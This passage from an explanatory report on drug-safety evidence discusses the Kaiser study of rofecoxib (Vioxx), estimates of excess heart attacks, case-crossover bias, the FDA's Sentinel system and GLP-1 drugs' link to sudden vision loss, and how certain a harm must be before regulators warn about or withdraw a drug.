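If smoking triples the risk, and 35% of users smoke compared with 20% of non-users, users will have a relative risk of 1.21 even if the drug has no effect. But smoking alone could never produce a relative risk above 3, even if every user smoked and nobody else did. Differences like this can therefore easily explain a 20% increase in a records study, but a fourfold increase is much harder to explain this way.

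A nested case-control study starts from the same kind of cohort but examines only part of it. Researchers find everyone who had a heart attack (the cases). For each case, they choose a few people of the same age and sex who had not had a heart attack by the date of the case's (the controls). They then compare the odds of taking the drug in the two groups. The odds ratio is close to the relative risk from a full cohort but takes far less work to obtain. Matching removes confounding by age, sex and calendar date, but other confounding remains.

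A case-crossover study includes only people who had the event being studied, such as a heart attack. It compares each person's drug use just before the event with the same person's use some months earlier. Genes, sex and lifelong habits therefore cancel out, even if nobody recorded them. The comparison can still be biased by changes over time, such as a worsening illness or the growing popularity of a new drug.

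### The Kaiser Permanente study

After VIGOR appeared in November 2000, the FDA's David Graham began a nested case-control study with Kaiser Permanente, which insures and treats more than six million Californians. In *Risk of acute myocardial infarction and sudden cardiac death* (2005), Graham, Campen and colleagues identified 1.39 million members who had filled an NSAID prescription between 1999 and 2001. Of these, 8,143 were hospitalized for a heart attack or died suddenly of heart disease. The researchers compared them with 31,496 controls.

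The main comparison was with celecoxib (Celebrex), another COX-2 inhibitor and the most common alternative to rofecoxib. Graham told the Senate Finance Committee in November 2004 that rofecoxib raised the risk 3.7-fold at high doses (above 25 mg a day) and 1.5-fold at lower ones. The published figures differed slightly because the team had revised the data to apply its enrolment rules correctly, according to The Pink Sheet's *FDA/Kaiser Study Revises Cardiovascular Risk For Merck's Vioxx*.

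| Rofecoxib dose | Cases on rofecoxib | Odds ratio against celecoxib (95% interval) | Odds ratio against past NSAID users (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 68 | 1.59 (1.10–2.32) | 1.34 (0.98–1.82) |
| 25 mg or less | 58 | 1.47 (0.99–2.17) | 1.23 (0.89–1.71) |
| More than 25 mg | 10 | 3.58 (1.27–10.11) | 3.00 (1.09–8.31) |

Although the study was large, its high-dose result depends on ten cases and eight controls. With three fewer cases, the odds ratio would have been about 2.5, and the confidence interval would have included 1. The result is credible because VIGOR, a randomised trial, had already found a large difference at 50 mg. The evidence against lower doses was weaker, since both intervals include 1.

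Rofecoxib's risk also appeared higher when compared with celecoxib than with past NSAID use, because people on celecoxib had slightly fewer heart attacks than past users (odds ratio 0.84, 0.67 to 1.04). This difference could be due to chance, a real benefit of celecoxib or faulty adjustment. Celecoxib users had more heart disease on record, and adjusting for this and other differences raised the odds ratio for rofecoxib compared with celecoxib from 1.32 to 1.59.

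The study also counted against the naproxen hypothesis. Naproxen users had an odds ratio of 1.14 (1.00 to 1.30) compared with past NSAID users, which showed no sign of protection, whereas Merck's explanation of VIGOR required an 80% reduction in risk.

Graham said the work took nearly three years. The data ended in December 2001 and he finished the main analyses in August 2004, so every heart attack in the table had happened before the FDA changed rofecoxib's label in April 2002. Some of the work was slow because a panel had to read the prescription histories of all the rofecoxib patients, without knowing who had had a heart attack, to determine their doses. Tablet strength was a poor guide to dose, since some patients halved the 50 mg tablets and others took two of 25 mg. Once Graham had results, a senior FDA official suggested that he soften his conclusion, according to KFF Health News'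 *FDA Silenced Expert on Safety Warnings for Vioxx, Sen. Grassley Says*. Graham submitted his final memo on 30 September 2004, the day Merck withdrew the drug.

### Other studies of rofecoxib

Graham's memo, which the encyclopedia entry *Drug Recalls* reprints in part, summarises three earlier studies of rofecoxib. A cohort study that Graham dated to 2002 found nearly twice the risk of serious heart disease among high-dose users as among non-users. A second cohort study found no increase but did not look at high doses separately. A case-control study that he dated to March 2004 found more heart attacks on rofecoxib than on celecoxib, at both standard and high doses.

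These results conflict less than they seem to. Both studies that examined high doses separately found an increase. In the study that combined all doses, a modest effect at ordinary doses could easily have hidden a larger one in the minority of patients taking high doses. Of the six studies of naproxen, three found some protection and three found none, as one would expect if the true effect was small and confounding biased the estimates in different directions.

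McGettigan and Henry (2011), in *Cardiovascular Risk with Non-Steroidal Anti-Inflammatory Drugs*, later pooled 51 records studies. The relative risk of cardiovascular events was 1.45 (1.33 to 1.59) for rofecoxib and 1.09 for naproxen. In studies that reported dose, rofecoxib's relative risk was 1.37 at up to 25 mg and 2.17 at higher doses. The narrow interval for rofecoxib overstates the certainty of the estimate, because the studies disagreed far more than chance would explain and pooling does not remove any bias they share.

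Five of the seven studies that looked at new rofecoxib users found a raised cardiovascular risk within 30 days, which is further evidence against Merck's claim that the danger began only after 18 months. However, some people may start a painkiller for what are really the first symptoms of heart disease, which could make the early risk from the drug look higher than it is. The review estimated a relative risk of 1.40 for diclofenac, an older NSAID, almost the same as for rofecoxib. Diclofenac was still sold without a prescription in some countries in 2011.

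### How many heart attacks rofecoxib caused

Graham's memo estimated that rofecoxib had caused 27,785 more heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths in the United States than celecoxib would have. According to a news report reproduced by PNHP, a doctors' campaign group, he based this on 92.8 million prescriptions between 1999 and 2003. In his testimony he called the figure extremely conservative and preferred his range of 88,000 to 139,000, based on VIGOR and APPROVe. Estimates like these multiply three quantities:

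$$\text{extra cases}=\text{years of use}\times\text{background rate}\times(\text{relative risk}-1)$$

If each prescription lasted 30 days, 92.8 million prescriptions amount to 7.6 million person-years of use. Assuming a tenth of that use was at high doses and the background rate was about 5 cases per 1,000 users a year, the Kaiser risks imply 27,785 extra cases. The following table starts from this estimate and changes one assumption at a time.

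| Assumptions | Extra cases |
|---|---|
| Kaiser risks from the testimony (1.5 and 3.7), background rate 5 per 1,000 | 28,000 |
| Same, but published Kaiser risks against past NSAID users (1.23 and 3.00) | 16,000 |
| Trial risks instead (1.92 and 5), same background rate | 47,000 |
| Trial risks, with use up to September 2004 added | 55,000 |
| Same, with a background rate of 8 per 1,000 | 88,000 |
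| Same, with a background rate of 13 per 1,000 | 139,000 |

The trial risks therefore explain only part of the gap. The estimate reaches Graham's range only if the typical American user was also much more prone to heart attacks. Changing the assumed share of high-dose use barely changes this result.

A background rate of 13 per 1,000 is high, slightly above the rate among the Tennessee Medicaid patients in Jüni and colleagues' calculation, who were much sicker than most trial patients. The whole Kaiser cohort had about 3.5 cases per 1,000 person-years, though rofecoxib users were probably older than its average member. It is reasonable to conclude that there were tens of thousands of extra cases, but the evidence isn't precise enough to distinguish 30,000 from 130,000.

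*Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* suggests a much larger number, potentially 1.3 million extra events worldwide. It multiplies 80 million users by the 16 extra events per 1,000 patients in APPROVe. But those 16 events occurred over three years of treatment, and in the paper's British data, 30% of the control patients on rofecoxib had been taking it for a month or less.

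The number of deaths is even harder to estimate. Graham said 30 to 40% of the people affected "probably died". In the Kaiser study 27% of cases were fatal, but most of those deaths happened outside hospital, where the researchers relied on death certificates and counted some deaths of unknown cause. Nobody knows whether heart attacks caused by rofecoxib were as deadly as others. VIGOR and APPROVe don't settle this, because neither found a clear difference in deaths. The possible totals range from about 7,500 deaths, which is 27% of Graham's lowest estimate, to about 56,000, which is 40% of his highest.

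### Could British records have revealed the risk sooner?

In the same British paper, published in March 2026, researchers examined how soon general practice records could have revealed rofecoxib's cardiovascular risk. They identified 3,218 rofecoxib users who had a first heart attack, stroke or diagnosis of heart failure between 1999 and 2004, and matched them with 10,745 other users. They ran a nested case-control analysis and a case-crossover analysis on the data available one, two, three, four and five years after the drug's launch.

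| | Nested case-control | Case-crossover |
|---|---|---|
| First significant result | After 3 years: 1.46 (1.18–1.81) | After 2 years: 3.94 (1.88–8.25) |
| Whole period | 1.18 (1.08–1.29) | 1.83 (1.53–2.18) |

The researchers concluded that case-crossover studies were promising for early detection. They also warned that rising use of a drug inflates the estimates from these studies, and the inflation appears to have been large in their own results.

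Over the whole period, 41.9% of cases were exposed to rofecoxib in the three months before the event, compared with 29.1% in the earlier reference periods. This gives a crude odds ratio of 1.76. But 37.5% of the controls, who had no event, were also current users on the matching dates. If 29.1% of controls had used the drug in the earlier periods, its growing popularity alone would have produced an odds ratio of 1.46. Dividing 1.76 by 1.46 gives a corrected odds ratio of 1.2, almost exactly the nested case-control result. The paper doesn't report the controls' earlier use, so this correction is rough. If that use was 33%, the corrected figure would be about 1.45.

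The problem is worse just after launch. If a harmless drug's use grows in a straight line from zero, then for a heart attack 12 months after launch, the design compares use in months 10 to 12 with use in the first six months. Average use is 3.5 times as high in the later period. For a heart attack at 24 months, the ratio is 1.9. Both values are within the confidence interval for the two-year result, so the 3.94 could be mostly or entirely due to growing sales.

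The nested case-control analysis does not have this flaw, because it compares cases and controls on the same dates. Its estimate after two years was 1.48 (0.95 to 2.32), nearly the same as a year later, but there were too few events for it to be statistically significant. This is a more believable early warning than 3.94, though differences between current and past users could still confound it.

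A Danish study by Abbasi and colleagues, which the British paper summarises, used a case-time-control design, which measures the trend in drug use among controls and removes it from the case-crossover result. The study detected the link with heart attacks after a year and a half, compared with three and a half years for a cohort study of the same registers. Comparing patients with themselves may therefore be faster, provided researchers correct for the trend.

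### The FDA's Sentinel system

The 2007 law that let the FDA order label changes also required it to build a system for monitoring drugs in health records. In that system, called Sentinel, insurers and health systems convert their records to a common format but keep them instead of sending them to a central database. The FDA sends each of them the same program, which they run on their own computers, and they return summary results. This protects patients' privacy and means the FDA doesn't have to design each study from scratch.

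Graham had only ten high-dose cases. A network with ten times as many patients as Kaiser might have had about 100. If the odds ratio had stayed at 3.58, its confidence interval would have narrowed from 1.3–10.1 to about 2.6–5.0. But more data doesn't reduce confounding, and a biased estimate can be more misleading when its interval is narrow.

The FDA can also use Sentinel to check safety concerns raised by spontaneous reports. In 2012 it used the pilot version after receiving many reports of bleeding in patients taking dabigatran, a new blood thinner. The FDA found that bleeding was no more common among new users of dabigatran than among new users of warfarin, the older alternative. Publicity was therefore a likely explanation for the large number of reports, but the first analysis did not adjust for differences between the two groups of patients.

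Insurance records have other gaps. They show that a pharmacy dispensed a drug, not that anyone took it, and diagnoses are codes entered for billing. The records usually omit smoking and medicines bought without a prescription. People also change insurers, which makes it hard to track harms that take years to develop. These gaps may help explain why Sentinel had published assessments of so few of the signals in the *BMJ* study.

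### GLP-1 drugs and sudden loss of vision

The most recent large test of record-based evidence concerns GLP-1 receptor agonists, which imitate a gut hormone to lower blood sugar and appetite. The best known is semaglutide, sold as Ozempic, Rybelsus and Wegovy. These drugs are suspected of causing non-arteritic anterior ischaemic optic neuropathy (NAION), in which poor blood flow damages the optic nerve and patients suddenly and painlessly lose vision in one eye, sometimes permanently. NAION affects about 2 to 10 of every 100,000 people over 50 each year. Diabetes, high blood pressure and sleep apnoea are common among people who take these drugs and may also raise the risk of NAION, so confounding is a serious concern.

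In July 2024, Hathaway and colleagues reported on patients at Massachusetts Eye and Ear, a specialist hospital in Boston. *Semaglutide and the Retina* reports that among people with type 2 diabetes, 17 of 194 on semaglutide developed NAION, compared with 6 of 516 on other diabetes drugs. The hazard ratio, a relative risk that accounts for time, was 4.28 (1.62 to 11.29). Among overweight patients it was 7.64, with 20 cases on semaglutide and 3 on other drugs.

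The absolute risk was unusually high, at 8.9% over three years for patients with diabetes who took semaglutide. *Current review of glucagon-like peptide 1 receptor agonists* points out that the hospital is a major referral centre, which may explain the high figure. Everyone in the study had seen a specialist in eye and nerve disease. The relative risk could also be wrong if patients on semaglutide came to the clinic for different reasons from the other patients.

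Studies of general populations mostly found smaller increases. Grauslund, Taha and colleagues (2024), in *Once-weekly semaglutide doubles the five-year risk of nonarteritic anterior ischemic optic neuropathy*, followed 424,152 Danes with type 2 diabetes and found a hazard ratio of 2.19. According to *Beyond efficacy*, a Danish and Norwegian study estimated it at 2.81, while a study of the US military's health system found that semaglutide users had about a third of the risk of other patients (odds ratio 0.36). Confounding or coding errors probably pushed the US estimate this low, since nobody has proposed that semaglutide prevents two-thirds of NAION cases.

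Cai, Hribar and colleagues (2025), in *Semaglutide and Nonarteritic Anterior Ischemic Optic Neuropathy*, tried to measure such errors. They used 14 databases covering 37.1 million people with type 2 diabetes, in a network that works much like Sentinel. They also checked whether the drugs appeared to cause any of 97 outcomes that none of them should cause. If a diabetes drug appears to cause many unrelated conditions in a database, that database's result for NAION isn't trustworthy. After this and other checks, only eight databases qualified for the cohort analysis and ten for a self-controlled analysis, which compared the rate of NAION in the same people on and off the drug.

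The self-controlled analysis gave a rate ratio of 1.32 (1.14 to 1.54), or 1.50 (1.26 to 1.79) when the researchers required a second diagnosis to confirm the first. Half of the databases showed no increase when analysed separately. In the cohort analysis, semaglutide carried a significantly higher risk than one comparison drug, empagliflozin, but only under the stricter definition. An earlier check of patients' notes suggested that 40% of people with the relevant diagnosis code did not have NAION. If such errors are equally common with every drug, they move the ratio towards 1 and make a real effect look smaller.

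Choi, Al-Aly and Xie (2026), in *GLP-1 Receptor Agonists or SGLT2 Inhibitors and Nonarteritic Anterior Ischemic Optic Neuropathy* (NAION), checked US veterans' diagnoses against doctors' notes and confirmed 85% of the diagnoses. Over three years, 39 of every 10,000 people starting a GLP-1 drug developed NAION, compared with 29 of every 10,000 starting an SGLT2 inhibitor, another type of diabetes drug, a ratio of 1.35. Both groups visited eye clinics equally often and had the same rates of other eye diseases, so closer examination of GLP-1 users probably doesn't explain the difference.

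Pharmacy Times' *FDA Requires Class-Wide GLP-1 RA Labeling Changes for Potential NAION Risk* (2026) describes two further analyses by the FDA. The agency pooled 126 randomised trials with 134,253 patients and found 15 probable cases, 10 on GLP-1 drugs and 5 on placebo. In Sentinel, it compared people with type 2 diabetes who started a GLP-1 drug with those who started an SGLT2 inhibitor or a DPP-4 inhibitor, a third type of diabetes drug.

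| Evidence | Relative risk (95% interval) | Cases per 100,000 person-years, GLP-1 drug against comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Hathaway and colleagues, diabetes patients | 4.28 (1.62–11.29) | About 3,000 against 600 |
| Grauslund and colleagues | 2.19 | 22.8 against 9.3 |
| Choi and colleagues | 1.35 (1.11–1.51) | About 130 against 98 |
| FDA's pooled trials | About 1.7 (0.6–4.9), calculated from the counts | 6.4 against 3.8 |
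| Sentinel, against SGLT2 inhibitors | 1.19 (0.91–1.54) | 30–32 against 31 |
| Sentinel, against DPP-4 inhibitors | 1.43 (1.02–2.01) | 30–32 against 26 |

The two Sentinel results are compatible, although only one is statistically significant. Their intervals overlap widely, and both include an increase of about 30%. A moderate unmeasured difference between patients could produce an increase of that size. The pooled trials avoid this problem but have too few cases to be conclusive. The Medical Letter's *In Brief* (2026) nevertheless names the pooled trials as the basis for the FDA's new warning.

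European regulators were the first to decide, in June 2025. EMA's *PRAC concludes eye condition NAION is a very rare side effect* (2025) reported that semaglutide roughly doubled the risk of NAION, adding about one case for every 10,000 people treated for a year. By comparison, rofecoxib caused about 70 extra heart attacks, strokes and other clots per 10,000 in the APPROVe trial. Two Danish register studies had helped prompt the European review. The new product information appeared on 30 September 2025, according to the Danish Medicines Agency's *PRAC assesses that NAION could be a very rare side effect* (2025).

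The FDA acted on 9 November 2026, 17 months after the European committee's conclusion and 28 months after the Boston study. It required a new entry under Warnings and Precautions for every GLP-1 drug, including tirzepatide (Mounjaro and Zepbound) and orforglipron, a pill it approved that year. Europe's 2025 label change covered only semaglutide. There is less evidence for the other drugs, and Cai and colleagues found no increase with dulaglutide. But patients had developed NAION on every GLP-1 drug then on sale, and a warning for semaglutide alone might have led people to switch to a drug with the same undetected risk.

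European advice is to stop semaglutide if a doctor confirms NAION, while the FDA tells doctors to consider stopping it unless the benefits clearly outweigh the risk. In the extra months, the FDA obtained a larger analysis of trials and its own Sentinel study, but both left the size of the risk uncertain, and the agency still calls the increase "potential". During those months, American patients had no label warning that sudden loss of vision in one eye might be a reason to stop the drug, although people who have had NAION once are more likely to have it again.

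## How certain a harm must be before limits change

European regulators and the FDA reached their decisions on semaglutide 17 months apart, probably in part because they accepted different amounts of uncertainty before acting. In 2004, David Graham, the FDA scientist behind the Kaiser study, told senators that his agency demanded so much proof of harm that dangerous drugs were bound to stay on sale.

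### Graham's argument

Graham argued from four premises:

1. The FDA usually approves a drug only if there is at least a 95% probability that it works. This protects patients from useless drugs.
2. After approval, the FDA applies the same standard to harm, so it treats a drug as safe until someone shows with 95% certainty that it isn't.
3. Showing a harm with that much certainty often takes extremely large studies.
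4. Nobody can carry out those studies.

The FDA relies on a statistical threshold when it approves drugs. Kennedy-Shaffer (2017), in *When the Alpha is the Omega*, describes how a P value of 0.05 became central to the agency's decisions, and defends it as a useful tool despite complaints that it is arbitrary. *Ethical and Scientific Issues in Studying the Safety of Approved Drugs* (2012), an Institute of Medicine report requested by the FDA, adds that the agency generally expects two well-controlled trials with statistically significant results. A useless drug has a 2.5% chance of looking significantly better than placebo in one trial, and about a 1 in 1,600 chance of doing so in both of two trials.

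The claim that the FDA applies the same standard to harm is too sweeping. Its rules require a warning when there is reasonable evidence of harm, and according to the Institute of Medicine, more than half of the 36 drug withdrawals in the United States since 1956 were based on case reports. One was the withdrawal of cerivastatin, a cholesterol drug with a rate of reported severe muscle breakdown more than 50 times that of similar drugs. Rofecoxib also fits the claim poorly, because the difference in heart attacks in VIGOR easily met the 0.05 threshold, and the FDA hesitated because it was unsure what had caused the difference. Graham's description fits best when a drug moderately raises the risk of a common illness, since case reports are then little help and only a large study can produce a significant result.

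He also overstated the difficulty of large studies, since Merck's planned pool of placebo-controlled trials covered about 24,000 people. But Merck had designed those trials to test new uses for the drug, and before 2007 the FDA had little power to order a safety trial.

### Confidence levels and the probability of harm

Graham compared the FDA's standard to waiting for a 95% chance of rain before taking an umbrella, when most people would take one at 80%. He also described a pistol with 100 chambers and 95 bullets. If someone removes five bullets, the pistol still has a 90% chance of firing, but by the FDA's standard it no longer counts as loaded.

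Both analogies treat a 95% confidence level as a 95% probability that the drug is harmful. But a P value assumes that the drug is harmless, so it can't give the probability that the drug is harmful. That probability also depends on how plausible the harm was before the study. Bayes' theorem combines the two:

$$\text{odds of harm after the study}=\text{odds before}\times\text{Bayes factor}$$

The Bayes factor measures how much more likely the data are if the drug is harmful than if it is harmless. In common situations it is at most $e^{z^2/2}$, where $z$ is the number of standard errors between the result and no effect. For a P value of 0.03, the maximum is about 10.5. The Institute of Medicine used this value to calculate the last column below, and the same formula gives the middle column.

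| Probability of harm before the study | Highest probability after P = 0.10 | Highest probability after P = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 10% |
| 25% | 56% | 78% |
| 67% | 89% | 95% |

When a result just reaches 90% confidence, the chance that the harm is real could be at most 4% or as high as 89%, depending on how plausible the harm was beforehand. If nobody had reason to suspect it, even a statistically significant result is probably a false alarm. By contrast, scientists had already described a way rofecoxib might promote clots before its large trials began. The Institute of Medicine gives more weight to an explanation proposed in advance than to one devised to fit a result.

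Graham's argument holds without the mistaken analogies. A significance test limits how often harmless drugs are wrongly flagged, but a study must also be large enough to limit how often harmful ones are missed. In the earlier hypothetical trial of a painkiller in 10,000 people, a harmless drug would have a 2.5% chance of showing a significant excess of heart attacks, while one that raised the risk by half would have only a 29% chance. If regulators treated every non-significant result as proof of safety, they would miss this harm about seven times in ten. Before approval, a trial that is too small counts against the company because its drug stays off the market, but after approval the same weakness keeps the drug on sale.

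### The FDA's reply

Sandra Kweder testified for the FDA at the same Senate Finance Committee hearing. She said in her prepared statement that some studies of medical records had suggested a cardiovascular risk, mainly at the 50 mg dose, while others had not. Smoking, high blood pressure, diabetes and high cholesterol all cause heart attacks, and researchers must account for all of these to isolate a drug's effect. She concluded that long placebo-controlled trials offered the best chance to learn whether the risk was real and how large it was. She said the FDA had hoped the Kaiser study might help but did not expect a definitive answer from it.

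She also objected to looking at heart attacks alone. She thought rofecoxib was the only drug of its type with a clear benefit for the stomach, and that patients would lose that benefit if it left the market.

Kweder's case is strongest for ordinary doses. According to the National Academies' 2012 report, relative risks below 1.5 can require control over confounding that only a trial may achieve. The Kaiser estimate was 1.47 for doses up to 25 mg but 3.58 for higher doses, and the higher estimate is much harder to attribute to smoking or diabetes.

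It is also misleading to say only that the studies conflicted, since those that examined high doses separately had found an increase. The Nation's Health reported that the Institute of Medicine, in a 2010 letter report on drug safety studies, warned that saying some studies found a harm and others didn't can be true but misleading if nearly all the well-designed ones agree.

Studies of medical records are often more reliable for harms than for benefits. Doctors choose a drug because they expect it to help, which biases comparisons of benefit, but they can't steer patients away from a danger nobody suspects. The Institute of Medicine cites a review of 58 comparisons between pooled trials and pooled observational studies of drug harms. On average, the two methods gave almost the same estimates (ratio 1.03, 95% interval 0.93 to 1.15). Individual studies can still be wrong. After the VIGOR results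 became public, cautious doctors may have kept rofecoxib away from heart patients, which would have made the drug look safer than it was.

Kweder explained how best to measure the risk, but Graham was asking what to do before the measurement was finished. By 2002 the label advised against long-term use of the 50 mg dose, while Graham thought the FDA should have banned that dose. For that decision, it mattered less whether rofecoxib had caused heart attacks in VIGOR or naproxen had prevented them. The National Academies committee recommends comparing a drug with whatever patients would take if it were unavailable, and a patient choosing between 50 mg of rofecoxib and naproxen had a higher risk of heart attack on rofecoxib either way.

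### The probability at which to act

Let $p$ be the probability that a drug causes a suspected harm. Let $L_w$ be the loss from waiting if it does, and $L_a$ the loss from acting if it doesn't. Acting has the lower expected loss when

$$p\,L_w>(1-p)\,L_a\quad\Rightarrow\quad p>\frac{L_a}{L_a+L_w}$$

If acting against a harmless drug is as bad as leaving a harmful one alone, the threshold for acting is a 50% probability of harm. A threshold of 95% makes sense only if the first mistake is 19 times as bad as the second. People carry umbrellas at a much lower probability of rain because getting soaked is worse than carrying an umbrella unnecessarily.

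Suppose a million people take a painkiller that may be causing 2,000 extra heart attacks a year. If regulators withdraw it, patients will switch to other painkillers that suit some of them less well. The extra pain and stomach bleeding are as bad as 200 heart attacks a year, and patients suffer them whether or not the withdrawn drug was dangerous. $L_a$ is therefore 200, $L_w$ is 2,000 − 200 = 1,800, and the threshold for withdrawal is 10%.

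Now suppose a drug with the same suspected harm treats a serious disease and has no substitute, so withdrawing it would do as much damage as 1,400 heart attacks a year. $L_a$ is then 1,400, $L_w$ is 600, and the threshold is 70%. If withdrawal did more damage than 2,000 heart attacks a year, the drug should stay on sale even if the harm were certain.

A warning prevents fewer heart attacks than a withdrawal because many patients keep taking the drug. In this example, it prevents 500 a year by leading doctors to switch or monitor the patients at highest risk. The harm it causes is equivalent to 20 heart attacks for the painkiller and 100 for the drug with no substitute.

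| Measure | Heart attacks prevented if the drug is dangerous | Cost of the measure, in heart attacks | Better than doing nothing above | Best of the three options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Painkiller: warning | 500 | 20 | 4% | From 4% to 12% |
| Painkiller: withdrawal | 2,000 | 200 | 10% | Above 12% |
| No substitute: warning | 500 | 100 | 20% | From 20% to 87% |
| No substitute: withdrawal | 2,000 | 1,400 | 70% | Above 87% |

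The last two columns differ because withdrawal has to be better than both a warning and doing nothing. For the painkiller, withdrawal is better than doing nothing once the probability of harm passes 10%, but it is better than a warning only above 12%.

The warning needs less proof than withdrawal because it prevents a quarter of the heart attacks while causing a tenth or less of the loss. If it led a random quarter of the painkiller's users to stop, the loss would be 50 instead of 20, and the warning's threshold would be 10%, the same as for withdrawal. A mild measure therefore needs less proof only if it mainly affects patients who are at high risk from the drug or get little benefit from it.

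### When to wait for more data

Regulators can also wait for a better study. Waiting is worthwhile only if the result could change their decision and the expected improvement in that decision outweighs the harm done in the meantime.

Suppose the painkiller has a 30% probability of being dangerous and, if not withdrawn, would stay in use for ten more years. Permanent withdrawal has an expected loss of 0.7 × 200 × 10 = 1,400, because the drug may be harmless. Waiting has an expected loss of 0.3 × 1,800 = 540 a year. Waiting for a study that would settle the question is therefore better than permanent withdrawal if the study takes less than about two and a half years. A warning in the meantime would cut the yearly loss to about 410.

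If regulators can reverse the withdrawal, suspending the drug during the study is better than waiting, because the expected loss is only 0.7 × 200 = 140 a year. Waiting makes sense mainly when an action is hard to undo or would prevent the study from finishing.

Drugs taken off the market sometimes return. FDA's *Guidance Recap Podcast* uses natalizumab (Tysabri), a multiple sclerosis treatment, as an example of a drug whose balance of benefit and risk changed with new information. Its makers suspended sales in February 2005, three months after approval, because of a rare brain infection. The drug returned in 2006 under a restricted-use program.

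Delay does more harm as more people take the drug. If the painkiller has 250,000 users in its first year, 500,000 in its second and a million in each later year, the expected loss during a two-year study is 405 if the study starts at launch and 1,080 if it starts two years later. In response to the complaint that trials take too long, the National Academies committee suggests that they often start too late. It would have favoured comparing rosiglitazone with pioglitazone in 1999, when both diabetes drugs were new. Many patients had not yet taken either, and there was less evidence of harm to make random assignment ethically difficult.

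Two million people were taking rofecoxib when Merck withdrew it, according to Senator Max Baucus. At the excess rate in APPROVe, each month of delay would have meant about 1,200 more heart attacks, strokes and other clots. Graham compared the toll to two to four airliners crashing every week for five years, though he acknowledged that a heart attack is less often fatal than a plane crash. In her statement, Kweder explained why better data were worth having but did not estimate the harm to patients while the FDA waited for the data.

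### Objections to an explicit threshold

How certain a harm must be before acting depends on how bad it is compared with the alternative, and people disagree about that. By Psaty's calculation, 1,000 patients like those in VIGOR who took rofecoxib instead of naproxen for a year would have about eight fewer severe stomach events and six more heart attacks. If one heart attack is as bad as four of those stomach events, patients should move to naproxen once the probability that rofecoxib causes the extra heart attacks exceeds 33%. If it is as bad as two, the threshold is 67%. If the two are equally bad, patients should stay on rofecoxib even if the extra heart attacks are certain. Reasonable disagreement about how to weigh these harms can therefore affect the decision more than another large trial would.

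One response is to publish the separate outcomes and let patients weigh them. The Institute of Medicine's *The Future of Drug Safety* (2007) does this with results from the Women's Health Initiative. Among 10,000 women taking oestrogen plus progestin for a year, there were 31 more cases of heart disease, stroke, lung clots and breast cancer than on placebo, but 11 fewer of bowel cancer and hip fracture. A woman who especially fears a hip fracture can give it more weight. Regulators still have to choose one set of weights when they decide whether to withdraw a drug. A fixed 95% rule also sets weights, at a ratio of 19 to 1, even if no one has defended that ratio.

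Experts also disagree about the probability of harm. In 2010, two FDA officials reviewed RECORD, a trial of rosiglitazone. Thomas Marciniak thought the trial's flaws were so serious that it offered no reassurance about heart risks. Ellis Unger found its results on deaths reassuring. The trial ruled out a 20% increase in deaths unless, among the patients it lost track of, about 16 more had died in the rosiglitazone group than in the comparison group. Unger thought that highly unlikely. The Institute of Medicine concedes that there is no agreed way to assign a probability of harm before a study. It suggests that rough ranges, such as 1–5% or 15–50%, are often precise enough for a decision, and that experts should state the evidence behind their choice.

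False alarms are a more serious objection. If regulators withdrew every drug that had exactly a 10% probability of being dangerous, nine in ten of those withdrawals would be mistakes. Patients would lose treatments that worked for them, and doctors might start to ignore the regulator. These harms belong in $L_a$. If lost trust from a false alarm is as bad as another 200 heart attacks, the painkiller's threshold rises from 10% to 18%. A 95% threshold would require the total harm from a false alarm to equal about 34,000 heart attacks. Regulators also lose trust when they act too late, as the FDA did with rofecoxib.

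A company that knew the threshold could try to keep the estimated probability below it, for example by disputing the plausibility of the harm or funding studies unlikely to detect it. But the existing approach is open to similar tactics. The National Academies committee notes that a badly run trial tends to make two drugs look alike, which can be mistaken for evidence that the newer one is no more dangerous. Regulators could make both kinds of manipulation harder by recording the losses and prior probabilities before they see a study's results.

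### Official standards since 2004

In a 2007 report, the Institute of Medicine called the FDA's weighing of risks and benefits "ad hoc, informal, and qualitative". It recommended a systematic approach that included, where possible, calculating the expected value of further research. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, also found that the FDA lacked criteria for deciding which safety action to take and when, according to Consumer Reports' *Drug Safety*.

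In its 2012 report, the Institute of Medicine came close to endorsing Graham's conclusion. It rejected any single formula for weighing evidence and advised regulators to consider both the chance that a decision is wrong and the consequences if it is. Regulators might need 95% certainty for one action, 75% for another and less than 50% for a third. The Institute also proposed a document for each drug that would set out its benefits, risks and the reasons for the FDA's decisions. After approval, staff who had not played a main part in approving the drug would keep the document up to date.

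The FDA now uses a structured framework, described in its *Benefit-Risk Assessment for New Drug and Biological Products* (2023). Reviewers assess the disease, the existing treatments, the drug's benefits, and its risks and how to manage them. For each, they record the evidence and uncertainties, then their conclusions and reasons. After approval, the agency may repeat the assessment when new information could justify a label change, a restricted-use program, a required study or, rarely, withdrawal.

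The framework partly follows the logic of the decision rule. The FDA accepts more uncertainty about a drug for a serious disease with no good treatment than about one for a minor condition with several. It also tolerates less risk when safer alternatives exist or when healthy people will take the drug. Calculations can inform the final judgment, but the guidance describes that judgment as qualitative and subjective and gives no probability at which the agency should act. Two reviewers could therefore agree on every entry in the framework and still disagree about whether a 30% chance of serious harm justifies a warning, a restriction or a withdrawal.

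## How often limits are tightened, and how late

Researchers measure how often safety limits change by taking every drug approved in a given period and recording what happened to it afterwards. The histories of rofecoxib, rosiglitazone and semaglutide don't show how often this happens to an ordinary drug, because all three drew unusual attention. Researchers' estimates range from about one drug in ten to more than two in three, mainly because they counted different events.

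### Counting later warnings and withdrawals

In *Timing of New Black Box Warnings and Withdrawals for Prescription Medications* (2002), Lasser, Allen and colleagues traced 548 drugs that the FDA approved from 1975 to 1999. They searched 26 annual editions of the *Physicians' Desk Reference*, a compendium of drug labels, for boxed warnings added after approval. Forty-five drugs acquired at least one, and 16 left the market for safety reasons. Five did both, so 56 drugs (10.2%) had a new boxed warning, a safety withdrawal or both.

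That percentage is low partly because many of the drugs had been on sale for only a few years. The researchers allowed for this with a Kaplan-Meier estimate, which calculates each year's risk from the drugs still under observation and combines the years. By this estimate, a new drug had a 20% chance of a new boxed warning or withdrawal over 25 years, and a 4% chance of withdrawal. Half of the withdrawals came within two years of approval, and half of all changes came within seven. The FDA thought the analysis overstated the problem, according to *Safety of drugs not known for years, study says* (2002).

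Lasser later worked on a longer study, *Era of faster FDA drug approval has also seen increased black-box warnings* (2014), which covered 748 drugs approved from 1975 to 2009. The Hospitalist reported that 15.2% had received a boxed warning and 4.3% had left the market. Half of the boxed warnings came after the drug had been on sale for 12 years. Researchers can only count warnings that have already been issued, so a short study underestimates the typical delay.

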